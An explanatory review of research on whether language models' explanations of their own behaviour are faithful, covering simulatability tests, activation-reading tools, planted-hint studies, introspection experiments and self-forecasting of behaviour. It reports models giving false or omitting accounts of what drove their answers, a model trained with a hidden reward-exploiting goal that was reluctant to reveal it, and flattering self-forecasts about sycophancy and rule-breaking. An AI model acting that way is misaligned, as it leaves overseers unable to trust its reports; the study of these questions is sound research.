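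Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations didn't improve predictions of the unusual behaviours that CHIVE collected, mostly from real conversations. They asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ, which seems likely. A description of a patient lists about a dozen features, and the explanation only has to identify the ones that matter. In a long conversation, the cause could be almost anything, including a default setting that nobody mentioned.

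### When the predictor already knows the answer

A low gain may mean that an explanation contained nothing useful, or that the predictor could already predict well without it. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of Mayne and colleagues' five predictors, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them. Qwen 3 32B, the weakest, rose from 65.0% to 76.9%. These figures give an NSG of about 23% for Gemini and 34% for Qwen, so normalising doesn't remove the difference. This suggests that an explanation's score depends partly on which predictor uses it, though the comparison is rough because Gemini made far fewer forecasts.

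Whether an explanation helps or harms prediction can depend on how strong the predictor is. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models to give fuller explanations, using CHIVE's reports as examples. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The strong predictors could already predict well from the conversation, and the explanations made specific, often wrong claims that misled them.

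The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Mayne and colleagues tried a version in which the predictor made its first forecast from the changed question alone, without the original question and answer. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main test, then scored highest in the Qwen 3 family. It gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor that sees one answer can guess most of the others. This version therefore counts information from the original answer as if it came from the explanation.

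### Written reasons and highlighted text

Hong and Roth used the test to compare two kinds of explanation. A feature attribution identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. Their software finds these by altering parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. A rationale is an explanation that the model itself writes. To make the two comparable, they put the attributions into sentences such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'."

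They tested three small models from 2024 on questions about Wikipedia passages. The models could reply "NA" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The changed input was a different question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini was the predictor. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of forecasts that exactly matched the model's answer, across 1,204 pairs of questions:

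| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

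Reasoning written before the answer helped the predictor most, followed by the influential sentence. Rationales written after the answer helped only a little. The reworded attributions were more fluent but nearly useless to the predictor.

These gains may partly come from leakage. The predictor prompts that Hong and Roth print contain the two questions and the original answer, but not the passage. Any explanation that quotes or summarises the passage therefore gives the predictor information it otherwise lacks. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning includes the observation that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The predictor correctly changed its forecast to "NA", but it had mostly learned a fact about the passage.

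Two of Hong and Roth's checks help separate the effects. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama by only 4.5 points, so extra text alone doesn't account for the 16.9-point gain from the influential sentence. But Llama's step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the predictor used it to forecast the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model. They doubt that leakage explains everything, because step-by-step reasoning was the only type of explanation that consistently helped when they trained a smaller model to imitate the original.

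The ranking also varies with the set-up. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from Llama's influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its reasoning remained large at 17.9. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for rationales in the Qwen 3 family, where explanations addressed to the user helped more than chain-of-thought reasoning. The useful parts of that reasoning may have been harder to find, because it averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations and just over 30 for the reasoning in Hong and Roth's study.

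### Tools that read activations

An explanation can also come from the network's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that produce one:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activations down into a few active features, each with a short label.

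The test used CHIVE's claims that particular edits change a behaviour. The predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could first call one of the tools up to five times. It could not alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

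| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help Opus 4.8 to predict Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more calls, allowing longer outputs, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings all made almost no difference.

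This was surprising because the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had planted through extra training. Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier to spot because they show up in the activations as something absent from the prompt. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can already read it, but the predictor still needs to know which part of the prompt causes the behaviour.

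The tools almost never provided this link. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of them (0.6%). The descriptions contained vaguer clues for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. These clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

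The tools did affect the predictions. In one case, the descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished between language models that can write text and those that can't, and Opus 4.8 correctly became more confident that a hint about this distinction wouldn't change Gemma's answer. In the Twitch case, where Gemma had copied "xqc" from an unrelated default setting, the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus wrongly inferred that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame, and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

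This negative result covers three tools that only read activations, and isn't evidence about methods that alter them. The cause might be present in the activations in a form that these tools can't express, or finding it might require the network's weights. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

The test also uses only behaviours whose causes investigators can find by editing the prompt. They need tools most when no such edit exists, for example when they want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation, but think that if a tool fails on the cases that can be checked, that is a bad sign for the others.

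Such tools could be defended as a way to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

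### Helping without being the cause

An explanation can improve forecasts by naming something that is only correlated with the cause, like the exclamation marks in the film reviews. If a model estimates people's incomes from their education but the explanation it gives is their occupation, the mistake can be detected only in pairs of cases that differ in one but not the other. Requiring realistic inputs makes this harder, because the more closely two features are correlated in real data, the fewer such pairs a dataset contains.

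Some of the gain may not depend on what an explanation says about the features. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A convincing argument for the original answer might reduce these errors by making the predictor more likely to repeat that answer. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the model's own.

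A true explanation can also fail the test. When GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which five people would die either way, it explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that was true, no better explanation exists, but it gives the predictor no reason to expect one answer over the other. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG doesn't account for explanations that express uncertainty. Researchers could address this by asking the predictor how often the model will choose each option, then comparing that forecast with the model's answers when the same question is repeated many times.

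## When are a system's accounts of its own strategy false?

Explanations can help predictors on average even if many of the explanations are false. To show that a particular account is false, researchers need independent evidence of what produced the answer. Sometimes they can get it from the network's activations.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest case is a simple sum in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influenced one another between the question and the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If, for example, the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be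 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

If someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers had considered that Claude might use this method or a memorised table of sums, but the paths they traced matched neither. The method Claude described and the one it used both give 95, so the researchers could find the mismatch only by comparing Claude's description with the computation.

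Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model does, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. Researchers can test a traced path by altering it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. For addition, they could alter the last-digit path and check whether only the last digit changes.

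The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because it can be a request for a demonstration. The school method is a good demonstration, and is false only as a description of what the network did.

Claude's written reasoning was accurate on one maths problem and sometimes false on another. When it computed the square root of 0.64, researchers found features in its activations for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it in the activations. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer.

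### Planted hints

Researchers can detect the influence of a hint without looking at activations. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

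Reasoning models do better, but they still often leave out what changed their answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Such rates need a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers even without a hint. Suppose a model moves to the hinted option in 20% of cases with the hint, and in 5% when researchers ask again without it. About a quarter of the changes may have nothing to do with the hint, and explanations of those changes that leave it out may be accurate.

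The test also becomes less informative as models learn to ignore the planted hints. If a model follows the hint on only ten questions out of 1,000, researchers have ten explanations to check and learn nothing about the other 990. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores planted hints may still give false accounts of answers that depend on something else.

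### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues looked for false explanations without planting anything. They call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five of their predictors read it and then wrongly forecast the model's answer to a similar case. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B.

These figures include errors that the predictors would have made anyway. Even with explanations, the five predictors got an average of 18% of their forecasts about GPT-5.2 wrong. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in about one case in 5,000. The actual rate was one in 13, so their errors cluster on the same cases. Misleading explanations would cause this, but so would cases that all five find hard with or without an explanation.

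Randomness in a model's answers could also account for some of the "highly misleading" explanations. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly, and their data imply that a forecaster who always knew the most likely answer would still be wrong about 6% of the time for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' rates of "highly misleading" explanations were 7.4% and 6.2%, so chance could in principle explain most of Qwen's rate but less than half of Gemma's.

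It would be better to ask the model each question several times and count the cases in which predictors were right without the explanation but wrong with it. Until someone does this, we know only that 5% to 15% of explanations failed to prevent a unanimous error. The share that caused one could be much smaller, but the figure also leaves out any explanation that misled four predictors out of five.

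### The dilemma with the genders swapped

One example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have matching occupations.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, which would endanger people outside the car's path. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so the women were in the car and the men were crossing. All of GPT-5.2's stated reasons still applied, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others. Both models chose the outcome that killed the men in both versions.

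Each model answered each version only once, so the answers don't establish that the models were protecting the women. A model that chose at random would produce this pair of answers a quarter of the time, and Mayne and colleagues picked the example from about 1,000 pairs. Asking GPT-5.2 each version 30 times would show whether gender decides its answer. If it nearly always goes straight in the first version and nearly always swerves in the second, gender decides. If it varies in both, its choice is largely arbitrary. In either case, its stated principle would be a false account of its choices, because a model that followed the principle would go straight every time.

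An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. When the description changed to a divorced Black woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. Its first explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status. Both had changed, so we can't tell which one mattered, and the different prediction could again be due to chance.

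Mayne and colleagues checked whether models tend to hide the influence of sensitive characteristics. In the income task, changing a person's education raised the rate of highly misleading explanations by about half, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. They conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the relevant features, and are not trying to conceal social bias. That conclusion is plausible, but the result is weak evidence about what happens when a model does rely on race, because explanations that omit race will usually be accurate if it rarely affects the answer.

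They also found that lower reported confidence may be a warning sign. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 improved forecasts by 16.8 percentage points when it reported high confidence in its answer, and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The same pattern appeared in all the proprietary models, but not consistently in the open-weight ones.

### Reports that change when nothing else does

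Another approach is to keep the situation fixed and check whether the self-report stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) applies this test to models' reports of their current state. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, they had to describe their "processing state" and rate how aversive it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

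In some runs, the models could also call a tool that claimed to reset their processing state and relieve "strain". It did nothing except return a message saying that the reset was complete. In other runs, they had a neutral tool that reported that the system was working. The table shows how the rating changed between a call to the tool and the next action:

| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
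|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The models decided when to call the tools. If they did so when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The neutral tool partly controls for this, but Opus and Gemini each called it only about ten times. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant.

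A larger problem is that the experiment held only the task fixed, while the models had to rate their own processing. If the tool's description changed that processing, a lower rating could be accurate. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, and a patient who takes one may truthfully report less pain.

In a follow-up that avoids some of this difficulty, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. No submission succeeded, so the models had no reason to lower their ratings, but Gemini's still fell by 2.41 points and Grok's by 1.12. Opus never called the tool under these instructions, and GPT-5.1 called it too rarely to measure an effect. This is good evidence that wording can distort Gemini's and Grok's reports of how a task is going. It doesn't show whether they describe their strategies accurately,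 because Szeider didn't ask about those.

### Admitting to stereotypes

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short answers about happiness to the ages and genders of the students who wrote them. The students were 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest wrote the most formal and cautious answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

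DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Words such as "stereotyping" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. Yet when the models judged the texts without source information, DeepSeek was right only 23% of the time with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude was right 94% of the time with an average of 67%. Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its judgement.

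The results don't really show this, because a model that judges poorly can still accurately describe why. DeepSeek gave the teenager's formal text to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, which is what we would expect if it treated formality as a sign of age, so its explanation that it relied on stereotypes may be true. The study does show that whether a model mentions relying on stereotypes is a poor guide to how often it makes these mistakes. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek, but mentioned this in only 2 of 114 explanations.

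The study is also small, with three texts on one topic, and Lee counted words without checking whether each explanation was self-critical. Someone could test the confession by rewriting the teenager's answer informally, without changing its content, and seeing whether DeepSeek now attributes it to the 17-year-old.

Lee's data could also support a planted-hint test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when it was told that the texts came from "a community-college biology final". If the model never mentions the college when explaining those errors, its explanations leave out something that affected the answers. Lee has released the raw responses, so anyone could check this.

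Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a similar gap between judgement and explanation in engineering tasks. When causes were hard to observe, language models often chose effective actions but gave the wrong reason why those actions worked. The models often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it when causes were easy to observe. Their explanations were equally coherent in both situations. However, these explanations were about compilers and training settings, not the models' own reasoning.

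### Do people do the same?

People also give false reasons for their choices without meaning to deceive anyone, which psychologists call confabulation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which people were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing the actual cause.

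The experiment closely resembles a planted-hint test, and the inference that Nisbett and Wilson propose could also explain Claude's account of addition. But the comparison fails in several ways:

- A person who draws on common beliefs about human choices is at least applying them to a human. Claude's account of addition describes how people add, and the network doesn't add that way.
- A reasoning model's written steps can help to produce its answer. The reasons people gave for choosing the stockings came after the choice.
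- The stocking experiment showed that position influenced the group, but couldn't show which individuals it influenced. Researchers can give the same model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and measure the effect on that question.

### Four possible causes

A false account could have at least four causes. The part of the network that writes the explanation may have no access to the process that produced the answer. The model may be imitating explanations written by people. Its training may have rewarded accounts that people like to hear. Or the model may be deceiving the listener. The first two could easily occur together, because a model without access to its own process can still imitate human explanations.

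If a model's account is false because the model lacks access to its own strategy, the account should stay false regardless of the model's incentive to tell the truth. It should also be no more useful than an outsider's guess, and researchers can test this by comparing the two. The design of language models doesn't rule out access, since the computation for each new word can use activations from earlier words.

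Anthropic suggests that imitation may explain the addition case. Claude could learn to explain arithmetic from human texts, but it had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance. One could test this directly by training two copies of a small model on the same sums, but giving each copy texts that describe a different method of addition. If both copies add in the same way but each describes the method from its own texts, the descriptions come from imitation.

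If training for approval causes false accounts, accounts should shift towards whatever the listener seems to want and become less faithful during the training stages that reward pleasing answers. The changing ratings in Szeider's experiment are consistent with the first prediction. To test the second, Mayne and colleagues' measurements of NSG can be used, which cover successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release intermediate versions. NSG generally rose during the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, although one stage lowered it. This counts against the idea that such training always makes explanations worse. However, the training also makes models more capable in general, and the test used mostly tables about patients, employees and bank customers, where no explanation is especially pleasing.

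A false account is deceptive only if the system represents the true reason and gives a different one because of its effect on the listener. The addition case shows no sign of this, and it is hard to see what Claude would gain by hiding how it adds. In a separate experiment, Anthropic studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it in the activations.

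A network may represent the true reason for its behaviour in a form the model can't report, so finding that reason in the activations isn't enough to establish deception. Researchers would also need to vary the model's incentive to conceal it. If the model's account becomes accurate when honesty has no disadvantage, the model had access to the true reason all along. To distinguish deception from a trained habit of pleasing people, researchers could suppress the features that represent the hidden goal and see whether the false account disappears.

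## Does a system know more about its own strategy than an outsider does?

A system can describe itself correctly without knowing anything that an outsider doesn't. Suppose someone asks a language model how it would label "not a good film", and it correctly replies "negative". Most people would have guessed that of any competent language model, so the reply isn't evidence that the model has information about itself that they lack.

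Privileged access is knowledge a system has of itself that an outsider with the same records could not have. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o fails this test, because that fact probably appeared in its training data or prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might pass, unless the training data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, since an outsider could then infer the same thing.

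Researchers need comparisons before they can credit a system with self-knowledge. They can give another model the same record of the system's behaviour and see whether it predicts the system equally well. They can also ask the system the same question about itself and about AI systems in general. If the general answer predicts its behaviour just as well, the answer about itself may only describe what AI assistants usually do.

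### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. In a typical question, the model was given the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of the text it would write to complete it. In others, it had to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then ran each prompt separately to check the prediction. They asked for a property of the answer because a model could respond to "What would you say?" by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

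At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then gave them extra training (fine-tuning) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B behaved. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour, whereas an observer who had memorised the old behaviour would have been wrong.

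Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, which means computing its answer internally and then reading off the property. That would give the model a real advantage over an outsider in predicting its answers, but it wouldn't show how the model reached them. A film-review classifier could predict its label for "not a good film" this way without any information about whether it counts words. The models also struggled to predict the third word of their output, or anything that depended on a long output such as a story.

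### Would a near-identical model do as well?

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly only because the two models have different training data and tendencies. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that a fair comparison needs an outsider as similar to the model as possible. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, including some versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

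Their test used pairs of very similar sentences, of which one was grammatical and the other wasn't. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If the model gives the first sentence 100 times the probability of the second, ΔDirect is about 4.6. For the other measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked the model about the sentences, such as which was better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. They then calculated how well each model's ΔMeta tracked its own ΔDirect and every other model's. If a model has privileged access, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect better than that of a very similar model.

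Every model scored above chance on both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues then examined the 294 pairs on which the models differed most. On these pairs, one model's replies matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. The researchers report the same conclusion for a second experiment, on word prediction.

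This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little self-knowledge before training. The questions were also about English, not the model. A model could rightly call a sentence grammatical even if it would hardly ever write it, so a mismatch with its own probabilities isn't clearly a failure of introspection. The objection about near-twins still applies, though, because Binder and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models that behaved differently.

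### Explanations from the model and from other models

Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured how much each explanation helped predictors forecast the first model's answers to similar cases. The table shows normalised simulatability gain, the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed. The averages cover the top three models in each family.

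| Family | Own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Reasoning models might gain this advantage by summarising the steps they had written before answering. But the Gemma models, which weren't reasoning models, still had a smaller, statistically significant advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection.

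The table also shows that an outsider's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own. The outsiders' task was unusually hard, because each one explained its own answer, which happened to match the model's, and hadn't studied the model that the predictors had to forecast. An outsider that had seen 100 of the model's past diagnoses might have helped the predictors as much as the model did.

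The advantage could also arise without introspection. If a model has learned that age is the main risk factor for heart disease, it may mention age when explaining one diagnosis and rely on age in the next. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour because both come from the same medical beliefs, even if the model has no access to how it reached the first diagnosis. Explanations from a near-twin would help test this, since a near-twin would share most of those beliefs.

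### Concepts injected into activations

A more direct approach is to change something inside the model and test whether it can detect the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To represent a concept such as "all caps", he recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. He then added the difference, a list of numbers, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On control trials, he injected nothing.

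*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the success rate as about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with a false-alarm rate of about 0%. The low false-alarm rate shows that the models don't always claim to detect something. The experiment also has a stronger control than the others, because an outsider reading the prompt could not tell whether Lindsey had injected a concept, or which one.

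Claude sometimes reported an injection immediately, before its own text could have provided a clue, such as repeated mentions of the ocean. Lindsey therefore concludes that the detection happens in the activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes two follow-ups. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the effect in open models and examined whether the model merely notices an anomaly because the injection makes the ordinary prompt look improbable. Rivera and Africa lightly fine-tuned models to detect injections, with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. Their models named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in training.

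These results are the best evidence that a language model can report something about its internal state, but they provide little evidence about whether it can report its strategies. Detecting a foreign concept is rather like noticing a loud noise. A model that can do it may still describe the method taught in school when asked how it adds two numbers, even if it uses a different one.

### Forecasting behaviour across situations

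People who rely on an AI system often want to know how it tends to behave, not just how it will respond to one prompt. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can accurately describe their own tendencies, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They count 12 models, with the three largest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) counted twice because they ran each with and without reasoning.

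Each evaluation measures a rate for each of several conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, with school and university subjects as the conditions. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to forecast its rates, then calculated the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means the forecasts don't help predict them.

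| Information provided | Who or what the forecast came from | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | +0.28 |
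| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking anyone | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. When models were given the exact items, a general question worked at least as well as a question about the model itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Reading its own records helped a model no more than reading another model's. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, each model's forecasts correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

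The figure of +0.04 is very low partly because of forecasts like that of Llama-3.3-70B, which predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject. A constant forecast can't show where the behaviour is more common, so it scores zero.

Measurement noise also limits every score. Suppose a model's true rate of giving in averages 30% and typically varies by 10 percentage points between subjects. With 20 questions per subject, each measured rate will typically be off by about 10 points too. About half the variation in the measured rates is then chance, and even a forecaster who knew the true rates would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for every model and evaluation, and excluded cases where it fell below about 0.71. With the exact items, the models' forecasts about themselves typically reached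 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain the poor results.

A null result also means little if there was nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.04 on a test of knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 on tests of whether models break rules while using tools. But on those tests the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, and anyone would find the rest hard to forecast.

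Forecasts based on the exact items still correlated slightly with the model's own behaviour (+0.12) after allowing for the other models' average behaviour. Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that reading the items carefully could produce the same result without any self-knowledge.

### The flattering bias

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation forecast a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they forecast higher scores for themselves, so they didn't simply prefer low numbers.

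The wording may explain some of this. When asked what it would do, a model often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero, but it estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In 27% of paired answers about the same item, the model gave zero for itself and a higher number for other agents, while the reverse happened in 3%. People do something similar when they answer "How often would you lie?" with their intentions instead of their record. Whatever the cause, a model's assurance that it wouldn't do something harmful is weak evidence that it won't. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

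### Do the results conflict?

The positive studies mostly asked about a single answer, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that this difference matters because the computation that produces an answer also contains information about it, which a model can be trained to report. A rate across hundreds of situations may not be represented in any one computation, in which case the model would have to estimate it from what it has learned about AI systems, much as an outsider would.

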